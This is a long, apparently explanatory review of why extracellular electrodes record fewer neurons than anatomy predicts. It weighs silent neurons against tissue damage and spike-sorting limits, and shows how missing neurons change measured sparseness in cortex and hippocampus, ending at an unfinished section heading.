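Letner, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Profiling neurons surrounding subcellular-scale carbon fiber electrode tracts enables modeling recorded signals*, reviewed evidence that silicon electrodes left in the brain can cause scarring, empty spaces and a loss of neurons within recording range. They then tested much thinner electrodes, carbon fibres 6.8 micrometres across, which they left in the motor cortex of rats for 6 to 12 weeks or more. After removing the fibres, they found where the tips had been and traced the surrounding cell bodies under a microscope, 945 neurons around 28 tips, or about 34 per tip. The density of neurons was almost as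 high as in the same area on the other side of the brain, though the cells near the fibres were stretched.

So an electrode doesn't have to destroy the neurons it is meant to record. But these fibres are thinner than a cell body. Tetrodes and silicon shafts push aside far more tissue, so we can infer little from this result about the damage they cause.

Suppose an electrode kills every neuron within 25 micrometres of its tip. That sphere has an eighth of the volume of a 50-micrometre sphere, so seven-eighths of the neurons within 50 micrometres survive. The dead neurons would have had the largest spikes, so losing them impairs spike sorting more than losing a random eighth would. But for damage alone to reduce 80 neurons to six, the electrode would have to kill nearly every neuron within 49 micrometres.

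Damage that develops over weeks also cannot explain the Allen gap, because Siegle and colleagues inserted their probes on the day of recording. Injury during insertion could have contributed.

### How many neurons a sorter can separate

Limits in spike sorting are a more serious alternative to silence as an explanation for the missing neurons. Pedreira and colleagues assume, for illustration, that a spike's amplitude falls with the square of distance and is 60 microvolts at 50 micrometres. At the hippocampal density, a full sphere of that radius would then contain more than 30 neurons with spikes between 60 and 70 microvolts. Much of a sphere's volume lies near its surface, so many of the neurons within range are close to the limit and have small spikes of similar size. A sorter would have to separate them by shape, despite noise.

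Pedreira and colleagues also ran the test that Rey and colleagues describe, in which expert operators recovered at most about eight to ten neurons. They simulated 95 ten-minute recordings, five for each number of neurons from 2 to 20. The neurons fired between 0.1 and 2 spikes per second, against background noise and smaller spikes from more distant cells. A neuron counted as found if one cluster contained at least half of its spikes and at least half of the spikes in that cluster came from that neuron.

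In the crowded simulations, the operators missed about 80 percent of the neurons that fired less than 0.5 spikes per second and about half of the faster ones. They seldom split one neuron into several clusters, so most of the losses came from merging several neurons into one cluster. A different sorting program gave very similar results. Real recordings are probably harder to sort, because Pedreira and colleagues left out overlapping spikes.

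The operators found an average of 6.5 neurons both in the simulations with eight neurons and in those with 17. Because their results levelled off, a count of about six units is little guide to how many neurons were active. With a single wire, sorting alone could therefore account for nearly all of the gap between 80 expected neurons and six units.

Tetrodes can separate more neurons than the simulated electrodes, so the simulations don't settle the hippocampal case. Pedreira and colleagues cite an estimate that a tetrode can separate up to about 20 neurons in a volume that contains over 100. If all 80 neurons had been active, a tetrode at that limit would have found 20 instead of six. On these figures, the limits of spike sorting could explain about 60 of the 74 missing neurons, and something else has to explain the other 14.

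Many of the missing neurons may well be silent, since Rich and colleagues report that only 20 to 50 percent of these hippocampal cells have a place field in a typical experiment. Suppose 28 of the 80 neurons (35 percent) are active. If most of those fire slowly and the sorter misses 80 percent of them, it finds about six. The missing neurons are then 52 silent cells and 22 active but unsorted ones. The result is close to the observed count, but the match is weak evidence because the 80 percent comes from single-wire simulations with at most 20 neurons. The example does show that silence and poor sorting can together produce the observed count, with each less extreme than it would have to be alone.

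There is also evidence that sorting and hardware affect how many neurons modern probes record. Ye and colleagues' dense probe yielded more responsive neurons than the sparser layout they simulated from the same recordings. Silence can't explain that difference, since the neurons fired the same spikes in both. In *Spike sorting biases and information loss in a detailed cortical model*, sorters isolated 10 percent of nearby simulated neurons, about the same share that the tetrode found in the hippocampus. However, some of the simulated neurons may have fired too rarely to isolate, so sorting may not account for the whole shortfall.

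A better sorting algorithm may not remove the limit entirely. Letner and colleagues modelled the spikes that their carbon fibres would pick up from the neurons they had traced. The results suggested that the positions of neurons around the tip limit how many clusters a sorter can identify, even in healthy tissue.

### What the count leaves open

Merging removes neurons from the count but leaves their spikes in the recording, so the total spike rate puts an upper limit on how active the missing neurons are. Suppose 80 neurons are within reach and all the clusters together, including the multiunit ones, contain 12 spikes per second. If the detection threshold catches every spike from those 80 neurons, they fire at most 0.15 spikes per second on average. The true average is lower if some of the spikes come from farther away.

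That limit is more informative than the number of units, but it doesn't show how the spikes are divided among the neurons. Each of the 80 neurons might fire 0.15 spikes per second, or six might each fire 2 per second while the other 74 are silent. A sorter could report six units in either case, because it can merge many slow-firing neurons into a few clusters.

Later work has sometimes assumed that the missing neurons were silent, which the count does not establish. *Beta Distribution of Human MTL Neuron Sparsity* (2015), a statistical model of recordings from the human brain, states that perhaps 90 percent of the cells within range of an electrode remain silent during an experiment. It then adds ten silent cells for every recorded one to see how the estimated code changes. This is a reasonable way to test how much silent cells would matter, but the factor of ten does not measure how many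 cells were silent. Some of those ten may have fired, and even responded to the pictures, but had their spikes attributed to another neuron.

The count is even weaker support for the claim in *The dark matter of the brain* that most neurons are permanently silent. It covers only the hours of one recording, and an experimenter who finds six units on Monday and six on Tuesday can't tell from the number whether they are the same neurons. To learn whether a particular missing neuron fires, the experimenter has to locate it without relying on its spikes.

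## Evidence from methods that do not need a neuron to fire

Cell-attached recordings can include the quiet neurons that an extracellular electrode misses, because the experimenter finds each neuron by touching it with a glass pipette. In the sensory cortex, these recordings have revealed many neurons that fire slowly and a smaller number that are silent. In the hippocampus, silent cells are much more common, and experimenters have made some of them fire.

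### A blind survey of the auditory cortex

For *Sparse Representation of Sounds in the Unanesthetized Auditory Cortex*, Hromádka, DeWeese and Zador recorded from awake rats whose heads they held still. They avoided anaesthesia because it makes neurons in the auditory cortex respond mostly with brief bursts and show little of their usual variety. They searched for cells by watching for the rise in electrical resistance when the pipette touches one, ignoring spikes. They also played the same sounds to every neuron, instead of looking for the sound that drove each one best. They could then combine neurons recorded one at a time to estimate how the whole population responds to a given sound.

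In the main set, 145 neurons were tested with 100-millisecond tones, most of them between 1 and 40 kilohertz. For each tone, the experimenters counted spikes in four 50-millisecond windows: just before the tone, during its first half, during its second half, and just after it.

Before the tone, the neurons had a median rate of 2.8 spikes per second and a mean of 4.9. The mean is much higher because a few neurons fired very often. The busiest 23, about 16 percent of the neurons, produced half of all the spikes.

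Most neurons responded little to the tones. Hromádka and colleagues called a neuron well driven if its rate rose by more than 20 spikes per second, equivalent to one extra spike in a 50-millisecond window. In any one window, fewer than 5 percent of neurons reached this level. The same was true of smaller groups of neurons tested with sweeping tones, noise bursts, or the calls of a jaguar, a whale, a frog and a tropical bird.

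The experimenters counted responsive neurons among the 100 they had recorded over enough tone repetitions for a statistical test. In any one time window, about 10 percent of neurons fired significantly more than before the tone, and a smaller share fired significantly less. Half of the neurons showed no significant change in any window at any pitch. Damage is unlikely to explain the lack of response, because unresponsive neurons were right beside responsive ones. In two pipette tracks less than a tenth of a millimetre apart, three neurons did not respond, one fired more during tones and one fired less.

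These unresponsive neurons had all fired at least once, because the experimenters kept only cells that did, to rule out glial cells, the brain's non-firing support cells. A pipette can find a neuron that never fires, but this rule excluded any such neuron from the sample. The survey is therefore good evidence about slow and unresponsive neurons, but it can't show how many never fire.

Few neurons were active at once. Half did not respond, many responses lasted for only one window, and only about a quarter of the significant responses exceeded 20 spikes per second. Narrow tuning does not explain why so few were active, since the neurons that responded often did so over a wide range of pitches. An electrode that picks up the combined spikes of many neurons would detect the rise in mean rate during the tone, from 4.9 to as much as 7.0 spikes per second (43 percent), but would not show that a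 small minority of neurons produced most of it.

Many of the most responsive neurons may be inhibitory. The seven with the highest rates during and after tones all had narrow spikes, which are typical of one common type of inhibitory cell. If inhibitory neurons account for much of the response, the excitatory neurons, which are the majority in cortex, respond even more sparsely than the population as a whole.

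Half the neurons were found to be unresponsive, but that share may be too high because the test could easily miss weak responses. For a neuron firing at the median rate, 20 repetitions of a 50-millisecond window add up to one second of recording and about three spikes. Even a doubling to six could easily fail the test, which was strict because it corrected for up to 15 comparisons per neuron. The choice of sounds may also have made some neurons appear unresponsive. Hromádka and colleagues deliberately used animal calls with no special relevance to rats, and they mention that the calls of rat pups might be different.

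Pipette recording also has a sampling bias. The pipette needs only a loose seal, so the experimenters could record from almost every neuron they touched, but a large cell body is still easier to hit than a small one. They discarded recordings in which the firing rate gradually climbed, since this can mean that the pipette has injured the cell. The rats were three to four weeks old, and adult rats might give different figures.

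### From slow neurons to silent ones

Hromádka and colleagues found that firing rates across the population were roughly lognormal, which means that their logarithms follow a bell curve. If the logarithms have mean μ and standard deviation σ, then

median rate = e^μ, and mean rate = e^(μ + σ²/2).

For a lognormal distribution, a median of 2.8 and a mean of 4.9 give σ² = 2 ln(4.9/2.8) ≈ 1.12, so σ is about 1.06. The most active 16 percent of neurons would then produce about 53 percent of the spikes, close to the half that the experimenters observed.

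Earlier studies had usually reported an exponential distribution, which contains more nearly silent neurons. In an exponential distribution with a mean of 4.9 spikes per second, 2 percent of neurons fire below 0.1 spikes per second, compared with fewer than 0.1 percent in the lognormal. Hromádka and colleagues argue that their method would have found such neurons, so the neurons must really be scarce.

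This argument relies on a fit that excludes every case in which a neuron fired no spikes, because zero has no logarithm. The experimenters grouped the tones by octave, and by their counts about 126 of 693 groups (18 percent) had no spikes in the window before the tone. Most of these zeros probably don't come from silent neurons. Some groups contained as few as eight tones, or 0.4 seconds of recording, and a neuron firing at the median rate would produce no spikes in about a third of groups that small. But an analysis that drops the zeros can't determine how many very quiet neurons there are.

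Levenstein and Okun examined the slowest-firing neurons in cell-attached recordings that O'Connor and colleagues had made in the mouse barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. Of the 106 neurons, 14 (13 percent) fired less than 0.01 spikes per second, though with so small a sample the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 8 to 21 percent. A gamma distribution fitted the remaining neurons better than a lognormal one because it allows for more slow cells. With the parameters they give (shape 0.38, scale 22.3), about 6 percent of neurons in the gamma distribution would fire less than 0.01 spikes per second. Some of the silent neurons may therefore belong to the slow end of the same continuous distribution as the rest.

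They estimate that, overall, about 15 percent of neurons in the mouse sensory cortex are silent, 25 percent fire between 0.01 and 1 spikes per second, and 25 percent fire more than 10 spikes per second. They call the "dark matter" of the cortex a "non-problem" because most of the neurons that electrodes miss do fire, but slowly.

They support this with a calculation about the Allen Institute's Neuropixels recordings, which contain about half as many units as anatomy predicts. The slower half of the sorted neurons produced 8.7 percent of the spikes. If as many neurons are missing as were sorted, and they fire at the same average rate as that slower half, they would add about 17 percent more spikes. The multiunit clusters in such recordings typically hold 20 to 50 percent as many spikes as the sorted units, which is more than enough to account for the missing neurons.

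Levenstein and Okun explain this wide spread of rates by the firing threshold, without requiring different kinds of neuron. A neuron's voltage fluctuates below the threshold and occasionally crosses it. The average voltage differs somewhat from one neuron to the next, and these small differences produce large differences in firing. Suppose the fluctuations have a standard deviation of 4 millivolts. Ignoring the spikes themselves, a neuron whose average is 10 millivolts below the threshold exceeds it 0.6 percent of the time. A neuron whose average is 15 millivolts below exceeds it 0.009 percent of the time, a seventieth as often. If this explanation is right, a silent neuron's average voltage may be only a few millivolts lower than that of a neuron that fires slowly.

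### Upper layers and calcium imaging

The cortex has six layers, and input from the thalamus arrives mainly in the fourth. *Experimental evidence for sparse firing in the neocortex* (Barth and Poulet, 2012) reviewed recordings from primary sensory areas and found that neurons in the fourth layer and below fire the most. Neurons in the layers above fire much less often, and some are silent. Activity below the firing threshold is widespread among these upper neurons, so they do receive input. The auditory survey shows only a weak version of this pattern. Firing rates were significantly lower in the second layer than in the others, but no other difference between layers was significant, and the experimenters knew the depth of each cell only approximately.

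These differences affect calcium imaging because imaging is clearest in the upper layers, so studies tend to sample the part of the cortex where silent cells are most common. They also miss isolated spikes. If an indicator reveals a lone spike one time in ten, a neuron that fires ten well-separated spikes during a session has a 35 percent chance of never appearing active. Genetically encoded indicators can add a further bias, since some types of neuron may produce more of the indicator than others. A great advantage of imaging is that experimenters can count cells that never brighten, but the count will usually be higher than the number that never fire.

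### Granule cells in exploring rats

Silence is far more common in the dentate gyrus. For *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration*, Diamantaki and colleagues recorded from granule cells while rats explored boxes and mazes. They classified 163 of the 190 recordings (86 percent) as silent. In these, the cell fired less than once per minute, and in all but two it did not fire at all. To confirm that each silent recording came from a neuron, they either filled the cell with a tracer and later found it under a microscope, or observed the spikes it fired as the recording broke down.

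The figure of 86 percent is biased in both directions. The experimenters often wanted active cells, so they abandoned many silent ones before the one-minute minimum, which makes the silent fraction too low. But they counted an active cell that they had not identified under the microscope only if its spikes had a "shoulder" typical of granule cells. About one granule cell in seven lacks this shoulder, so the rule probably excluded about three active cells, making the silent fraction too high.

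A larger concern is that 67 of the silent recordings came from the group's earlier work. *Priming Spatial Activity by Single-Cell Stimulation in the Dentate Gyrus* (2016) describes an experiment on 67 silent granule cells, apparently the same ones. If the experimenters chose those cells because they were silent, the cells should not count towards an estimate of how common silence is. Without them, a large majority of the recordings are still silent (96 of 123, or 78 percent).

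However, the recordings could be as short as a minute, and a cell that averages 0.02 spikes per second has a 30 percent chance of not firing in that time. Of the 11 active cells whose firing clearly depended on the rat's location, eight had a single place field. Such a cell also appears silent until the rat enters its field, and perhaps for the whole session if the field is in another environment.

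Some granule cells may nevertheless fire less because of their anatomy. Diamantaki and colleagues reconstructed the dendrites, the branches that receive input, of six active and seven silent cells. The active cells tended to have longer outer branches, while the silent cells had more branches leaving the cell body but shorter ones close to it. A statistical classifier using these measurements correctly identified 11 of the 13 cells as active or silent. With so few cells, this is only weak evidence that anatomy helps determine which ones fire.

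### Turning silent cells into place cells

Experiments in CA1, the hippocampal region best known for its place cells, have tested more directly whether a neuron's silence is permanent or temporary. According to the review *CA1 pyramidal cells have diverse biophysical properties*, 30 to 70 percent of CA1 pyramidal cells that can fire under other conditions do not fire spontaneously or at any particular place in a maze.

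Whole-cell recording can show what happens inside a silent cell, because the pipette breaks through the membrane and measures the voltage directly. *Intracellular determinants of hippocampal CA1 place and silent cell activity* (2011) reports that place cells had lower firing thresholds than silent cells in rats exploring a new maze. The voltage of place cells below the threshold also rose to a peak at particular locations, while that of silent cells stayed flat. One might conclude from the flat voltage that silent cells receive no useful information about the animal's location.

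A later experiment showed otherwise. In 2012, according to Janelia's *Voltage dependence of dendritic integration*, Albert Lee's laboratory at the American research institute injected a steady current into silent CA1 cells while rats moved about. The current raised a cell's voltage slightly, by the same amount wherever the rat was.

Raising the voltage of silent cells made them fire at particular locations, as place cells do, and a peak appeared in their voltage below the threshold. The change was sudden and reversible. If the boost had only shifted the voltage uniformly, a cell with a flat voltage of −60 millivolts and a threshold of −45 would have stayed silent at −55 after a 5-millivolt boost, and any boost large enough to make it fire would have made it fire everywhere.

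The cells must therefore have been receiving information about location that did not show up in the voltage of the cell body. *The interplay between somatic and dendritic inhibition promotes the emergence and stabilization* presents a computer model of how this could work. In the model, ten input neurons have place fields spread evenly along a track and connect to one CA1 neuron with different strengths. The inputs arrive on the dendrites, and the voltage of the cell body affects how well they reach it. On the first lap the neuron is silent. On the second lap, a sufficiently strong uniform current lets the inputs reach the cell body, and the neuron becomes a place cell. The connections barely change between the laps, so the neuron doesn't have to learn anything.

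The CA1 experiment is strong evidence that a silent cell can be a working cell whose inputs temporarily have no effect. It doesn't establish that every silent cell has a hidden place field, and the experimenter supplied the current. But the CA1 review reports that about 20 percent of silent cells abruptly turn into place cells on their own.

Making a cell fire can also have effects that outlast the stimulation. In *Place and behavioral modulation of hippocampal neurons during immobility*, experimenters made single CA1 cells fire while an animal sat still at one spot on a track. Of 44 stimulated cells, 11 developed a new place field at that spot. The click used to make the animal stop had this effect on its own in only 2 of 80 cells. The rate may be different for silent CA1 cells.

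It is less clear what normally keeps a CA1 cell silent. The 2011 recordings suggest that a higher firing threshold is part of the reason, but Heredi and colleagues found that place cells and silent cells in mice had similar electrical properties and similar densities of excitatory and inhibitory synapses. Place cells did have larger spines, the small bumps on dendrites where most excitatory input arrives, and larger spines generally have stronger synapses. Experience can strengthen synapses, so a cell that is silent because its synapses are weak may not stay silent. The two results may be compatible, since the rats were in a new maze and the mice returned to the same environment for days.

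### Are most neurons permanently silent?

In *The dark matter of the brain*, Ovsepian puts the share of silent neurons at 60 to 90 percent and proposes that many are left over from evolution. Ovsepian argues that neural circuits are versatile and that inhibition can switch off the ones an animal no longer needs. These circuits accumulate because natural selection can't remove circuits that have no effect on behaviour. Stress or disease may sometimes release them from inhibition and cause psychiatric symptoms.

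The evidence for permanent silence is weak. The range of 60 to 90 percent includes neurons that fire very sparsely as well as those that supposedly never fire. It also draws on the auditory cortex survey, which Ovsepian lists as calcium imaging and cites as evidence that fewer than 10 percent of neurons fire in response to sounds. Every neuron in that survey fired, but most did not fire significantly more during a given window.

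Ovsepian also cites recordings from the rat hippocampus as evidence that silence is not a side effect of anaesthesia. The researchers isolated cells under barbiturates, which make these neurons fire more. Nearly two-thirds of the cells then fired no spontaneous spikes while the rats were awake and moving freely. These silent cells had fired under the drug, and they fired again when the researchers re-anaesthetised the rats or stimulated the cells' axons.

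For cats, Ovsepian gives a figure of more than 90 percent, based on recordings from silicon electrode arrays. These arrays can't detect inactive cells, so the figure must depend on an uncertain estimate of how many neurons were within reach.

A comparison with the retina is more persuasive. Ovsepian notes that similar recordings there find about 80 percent of neurons active, which suggests that equipment isn't the only reason for the shortfall elsewhere. However, experimenters can lay the retina flat against an electrode array, so that the cells of interest form a thin layer next to the contacts. Neurons in the cortex are much harder to reach and to sort.

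No recording can prove that a neuron will never fire, and most are too short even to show that it fires very rarely. If spikes occur at random with a constant average rate, a neuron that averages three spikes in a given period has about a 5 percent chance (e⁻³) of firing none. After a time T without a spike, an experimenter can therefore be 95 percent confident only that the neuron fires, on average, less than once every T/3.

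| Time observed without a spike | The neuron could still fire about once every |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 20 seconds |
| 5 minutes | 100 seconds |
| 30 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 24 hours | 8 hours |

The granule cells were recorded for at least one minute, but it takes five minutes without a spike to show that a neuron meets the convention for silence of 0.01 spikes per second. Real neurons may have to be recorded for longer because their spikes cluster. For example, a place cell can fire dozens of spikes in one corner of a room and none anywhere else.

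Longer recordings help only if the conditions vary. Neuroskeptic objects that a wider range of stimuli might activate the silent cells. Barth and Poulet likewise warn that experimenters may underestimate the fraction of responsive cells if the stimulus is wrong for the neurons they test. The animal's internal state can have a similar effect. *Stimulus selectivity and brain state underlie sparse activity in mouse* (2019) points out that responses to the same stimulus vary from trial to trial as synapses and excitability change, which can make activity look sparse. Ovsepian accepts that inactive neurons might be narrowly tuned, but doubts that this can explain silence on such a scale.

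Some experimental evidence supports the role of inhibition in Ovsepian's account. *A latent pool of neurons silenced by sensory-evoked inhibition can be recruited* describes neurons in the sensory cortex that did not respond to whisker touch. The results suggest that strong inhibition suppressed these neurons while the animals performed a touch task. Activating them with light changed the animals' performance. These neurons were unresponsive rather than silent, but inhibited neurons are unlikely to be obsolete if they can influence behaviour as soon as they start firing.

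The evolutionary argument has another weakness. Ovsepian holds that the brain uses a lot of energy to keep its dormant neurons inhibited. An animal with fewer of them would then need less food, so natural selection could favour it even if the neurons never affected behaviour.

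## How missing neurons change measured sparseness

Leaving a quiet neuron out of the data makes a neural code look denser than it is, whatever keeps the neuron quiet. In the invented example of twelve neurons and five sounds, the share of neurons responding to each sound rose from 15 to 35 percent as the experimenter lost some neurons and dropped others. That example treated each neuron as either responding or not, but real firing rates are graded, so researchers usually measure sparseness with a formula that uses the rates.

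### The activity ratio

The most common formula goes back to Treves and Rolls (1991), in *What determines the capacity of autoassociative memories in the brain?*, a theoretical study of memory networks. For a list of N firing rates r, the activity ratio is

a = (mean of r)² / (mean of r²).

If all the rates are equal, a is 1. If k of them are equal and the rest are zero, a is k/N, so the ratio is a graded version of the fraction of neurons that are active. Multiplying every rate by the same number leaves a unchanged, while adding the same amount to every rate raises it.

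Vinje and Gallant (2000), in *Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, turned the ratio into a sparseness score:

S = (1 − a) / (1 − 1/N).

S is 0 when all the rates are equal and 1 when only one of them is above zero. For example, if a neuron fires 8 spikes per second to one sound, 2 to another and none to three more, the mean is 2 and the mean of the squares is 13.6. That gives a = 4/13.6 = 0.29 and S = 0.88. With hundreds of rates, S is almost exactly 1 − a. For rates that follow an exponential distribution, a and S are both 0.5, so 0.5 is a useful reference point.

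S measures lifetime sparseness when the list holds one neuron's responses to many stimuli, and population sparseness when it holds many neurons' responses to one stimulus. The two can differ greatly. Suppose, as before, that two of twelve neurons respond equally to every sound and the other ten never fire. Population sparseness is then 0.91 for each sound, but both active neurons have a lifetime sparseness of 0.

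Berkes, White and Fiser (2009), in *No evidence for active sparsification in the visual cortex*, note that average lifetime and population sparseness are equal if the neurons are statistically independent. The neurons also need to have similar average rates. To see why, suppose that a large number of independent neurons all have the same lifetime activity ratio but different average rates m. For any one stimulus, the mean response across the population is close to the mean of m, and the mean squared response is close to the mean of m² divided by the lifetime ratio. Therefore

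a(population) = a(lifetime) × a(average rates),

where the last term is the activity ratio of the neurons' average rates. It equals 1 only if every neuron has the same average. If both terms on the right are 0.5, average lifetime sparseness is 0.5 but population sparseness is 0.75. Berkes and colleagues avoid most of this difference by rescaling each neuron's rates before they compare neurons.

Many electrode studies recorded one neuron at a time and used lifetime sparseness as a substitute for population sparseness. This substitution is risky even when no neurons are missing. *Contrast normalization contributes to a biologically-plausible model of receptive-field development in primary visual cortex* notes that the two measures are surprisingly poorly correlated for some coding schemes. Selecting neurons by their responses can also bias the estimate. Rolls and Tovee (1995), in *Sparseness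 of the neuronal representation of stimuli in the primate temporal visual cortex*, showed macaques 68 pictures but analysed neurons they had selected for responding mainly to faces. The average over those neurons describes the selected group, and the rest of the area could be sparser or denser.

### Putting the silent neurons back

Suppose the recorded neurons are a fraction f of the population and all the others have a rate of zero. Including the others adds zeros to the list. The sum of the rates and the sum of their squares stay the same, but the list becomes 1/f times as long, so both means shrink by a factor of f. The top of the activity ratio contains the mean squared, so it shrinks by f², while the bottom shrinks by f. This leaves

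a(true) = f × a(recorded).

If the recorded neurons have an activity ratio of 0.5 and make up a tenth of the population, the true ratio is 0.05, and sparseness rises from about 0.5 to 0.95. The table applies this correction to some of the fractions from earlier sections, assuming a recorded ratio of 0.5 throughout.

| Assumption about the missing neurons | f | True a | True S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 percent of neurons are silent, as Levenstein and Okun estimate for mouse sensory cortex | 0.85 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
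| Every neuron missing from the Allen count before quality checks is silent | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.77 |
| Nine neurons are silent for each one recorded | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.95 |

The correction is large only if most neurons are silent, and it applies only to population sparseness. A neuron that never fires has a lifetime ratio of zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so any average of lifetime sparseness excludes it even when the experimenter knows it is there. Population sparseness is likewise undefined for any stimulus or time bin in which no recorded neuron fires, and Berkes and colleagues discarded all such bins.

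Missing neurons that fire slowly have a weaker effect than silent ones. Suppose the missing neurons respond at c times the average rate of the recorded ones, with the same relative spread. Then

a(true) = a(recorded) × [f + (1 − f)c]² / [f + (1 − f)c²].

This is the formula for silent neurons when c = 0, and when c = 1 the ratio doesn't change because the recorded neurons are a fair sample. If f is 0.1 and the missing neurons fire at a tenth of the recorded rate, the true ratio is about 0.17 and S is 0.83, compared with 0.95 if they were silent. Correcting a sparseness estimate therefore requires knowing whether the missing cells are silent or just slow. The multiunit clusters can help, since the slow neurons in this example produce nearly half of all spikes.

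Merging several neurons into one unit also lowers measured sparseness. If two independent neurons have the same exponential distribution of responses, S is 0.5 for each but 0.33 for their sum. Berkes and colleagues recorded multiunit activity, so they describe their sparseness values as lower bounds.

### Olshausen and Field's estimate

The best-known attempt to estimate how many neurons electrodes miss because of low firing rates concerns the primary visual cortex, or V1, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex. It relies on the fact that spikes use energy. Studies of the brain's energy use suggest that neurons in the primate cortex average about one spike per second. In Carandini, Demb and colleagues (2005), *Do We Know What the Early Visual System Does?*, a review with sections by different authors, Olshausen points out that many published recordings have background rates well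 above that. Olshausen attributes this to searching for neurons with a single microelectrode, which steers experimenters towards the more active ones.

Olshausen (2004), in *What is the other 85% of V1 doing?*, presents the sampling calculation from work with David Field. It assumes that neurons' average rates follow an exponential distribution with mean μ, and that experimenters find only the neurons that fire above a threshold θ. Then

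share of neurons found = e^(−θ/μ), and measured mean rate = μ + θ.

The measured mean is the threshold plus the true mean, μ, because an exponential distribution has the same shape above any threshold, so the neurons that pass exceed it by μ on average. If the true mean and the threshold are both one spike per second, experimenters find 37 percent of the neurons and measure a mean of two spikes per second.

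Under the same assumptions, the rates of the neurons found still have a variance of μ², which is 1 here, so their mean square is 2² + 1 = 5. Their activity ratio is 4/5, and S across average rates is 0.2, compared with 0.5 for the whole population. These values measure how unevenly spikes are spread across neurons over a long period. For the response to a single stimulus, the product formula above applies. If each neuron has a lifetime ratio of 0.5 and the neurons are independent, leaving out the missed neurons lowers population sparseness from 0.75 to 0.6.

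An experimenter who knew that 63 percent of the neurons were missing, and assumed they were silent, would correct the ratio of 0.8 to 0.37 × 0.8 = 0.29. That gives S = 0.71, so the correction replaces an estimate 0.3 below the true value of 0.5 with one 0.2 above it. The missing neurons in this model average 0.42 spikes per second, so treating them as zeros exaggerates the difference between them and the recorded neurons.

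The calculation depends heavily on the assumed distribution of firing rates. The cell-attached survey of awake rats found roughly lognormal rates, with a median of 2.8 and a mean of 4.9 spikes per second. A threshold of one spike per second would remove only about 17 percent of such neurons. The table applies that threshold to several distributions. Its last row keeps the relative spread of the rats' rates but lowers the mean to one spike per second.

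| Distribution of average rates | True mean | Share found | Measured mean | True S | Measured S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 1.0 | 37% | 2.0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Exponential | 4.0 | 78% | 5.0 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| Exponential | 4.9 | 82% | 5.9 | 0.50 | 0.41 |
| Lognormal | 4.9 | 83% | 5.7 | 0.67 | 0.62 |
| Lognormal | 1.0 | 30% | 2.4 | 0.67 | 0.43 |

The share of neurons lost depends mostly on how the threshold compares with the true average rate, and less on whether the distribution of rates is lognormal. At a mean of 4.9, an exponential distribution loses almost the same share as a lognormal one, and at a mean of 1 the lognormal loses more. The threshold removes most neurons if the energy budget is a good guide to primate visual cortex, but fewer than one in five if the cortex is as active as it was in the young rats.

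Olshausen estimates that experimenters have missed the 50 to 60 percent of V1 neurons that fire at low rates, another 5 to 10 percent that have small spikes, and another 5 to 10 percent that are unresponsive. If these groups do not overlap, experimenters have missed 60 to 80 percent of V1 neurons. Olshausen allows for some overlap and considers 40 percent a generous estimate of the share that has been adequately sampled.

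That figure is best treated as an illustration, because it assumes a mean of one spike per second and a sharp threshold at the same value. Olshausen also plots the results for a mean of 4. In that case, low rates would remove only 22 percent of neurons, and the share sampled would be at least 58 percent, even with no overlap. The threshold is just as uncertain. An experimenter who finds cells by ear may well miss a neuron that fires every two seconds, but spike sorting can recover neurons that fire much less often. A rule of at least 100 spikes in half an hour would remove only about 5 percent of an exponential population with a mean of 1.

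The 85 percent in the title combines this sampling estimate with a separate one. Models of V1 neurons typically explain 30 to 40 percent of the variance in responses to natural scenes. Multiplying this by the 40 percent of neurons sampled gives 12 to 16 percent, which leaves roughly 85 percent of V1's function unaccounted for. This calculation treats every unsampled neuron as completely unexplained. Existing models might predict those neurons about as well as the sampled ones, but nobody can know that before recording from them.

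### Imaging awake monkeys

In *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes* (2018), Tang, Zhang and colleagues used calcium imaging, so they did not have to find neurons by searching for spikes. They recorded all the responsive neurons they could find in layer 2 of a patch of V1 less than a millimetre wide, 1,225 in one macaque and 982 in another. While the monkeys kept their eyes on a small white spot, the experimenters showed 2,250 patches of natural scenes for one second each and repeated the whole set three times. The calcium indicator's signal stays roughly linear at firing rates between 10 and 150 spikes per second, so strong responses did not saturate it.

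Tang and colleagues measured each neuron's largest response to any image. For each image, they then counted the neurons that exceeded half of their own maximum. The average was 6.0 neurons in the first monkey and 4.1 in the second, or 0.49 and 0.42 percent of those recorded. They describe this as about ten times sparser than earlier measurements implied.

Tang and colleagues also calculated what percentage of images drove the average neuron past half its maximum, and got 0.49 and 0.41 percent. This average has to match the average percentage of neurons that an image drove past half-maximum, because both count the same pairs of neurons and images and divide by the total number of pairs. They take the match as a sign that lifetime and population sparseness go together, but it would occur even if a handful of images activated hundreds of neurons and the rest activated none.

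Counting responses above half-maximum is also a much stricter measure than S. If a neuron's responses to the 2,250 images followed an exponential distribution, S would be 0.5 and its largest response would be around eight times its average. Only about 42 images, or 1.9 percent, would evoke more than half that maximum. If its responses were lognormal, with the same relative spread as the rats' average rates, S would be 0.67 and only about 0.3 percent of images would exceed half the maximum. The result of about 0.5 percent lies between these two percentages. It is not equivalent to an activity ratio of 0.005, which would mean a sparseness of 0.995.

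The half-maximum count also depends on the size of the image set. The exponential neuron would exceed half its maximum for about 6 percent of images in a set of 225, because a smaller set is less likely to contain an image that drives it unusually hard. Noise raises the measured maximum, as a larger set does, because the highest of 2,250 responses is partly luck and three repetitions don't average out much of the noise.

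Tang and colleagues' "0.49 and 0.41" are percentages of images, but *Latency shortening with enhanced sparseness and responsiveness in V1 during active visual sensing* compares them with its own lifetime sparseness scores and finds them somewhat lower. On the S scale, 0.49 would mean an only moderately sparse code.

Testing how much information the strongest responses carry reveals more about the code. Tang and colleagues trained a decoder to identify which of 2,250 images a monkey was seeing. Using all the responses, it was right 54 percent of the time for the first monkey and 38 percent for the second, compared with 0.04 percent for guessing. When they kept only the strongest 0.5 percent of responses and set the rest to zero, accuracy was still 28 and 21 percent. Removing only those strongest responses cut accuracy by about half, and removing the top 5 percent left the decoder almost useless.

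A few strong responses carry a large share of the information, but the weaker ones matter too. The decoder needed the top 40 percent of responses in one monkey and the top 30 percent in the other to reach 99 percent of its full accuracy. It would not need so many if 0.5 percent of the neurons were active and the rest were effectively off.

### Why electrode recordings look less sparse

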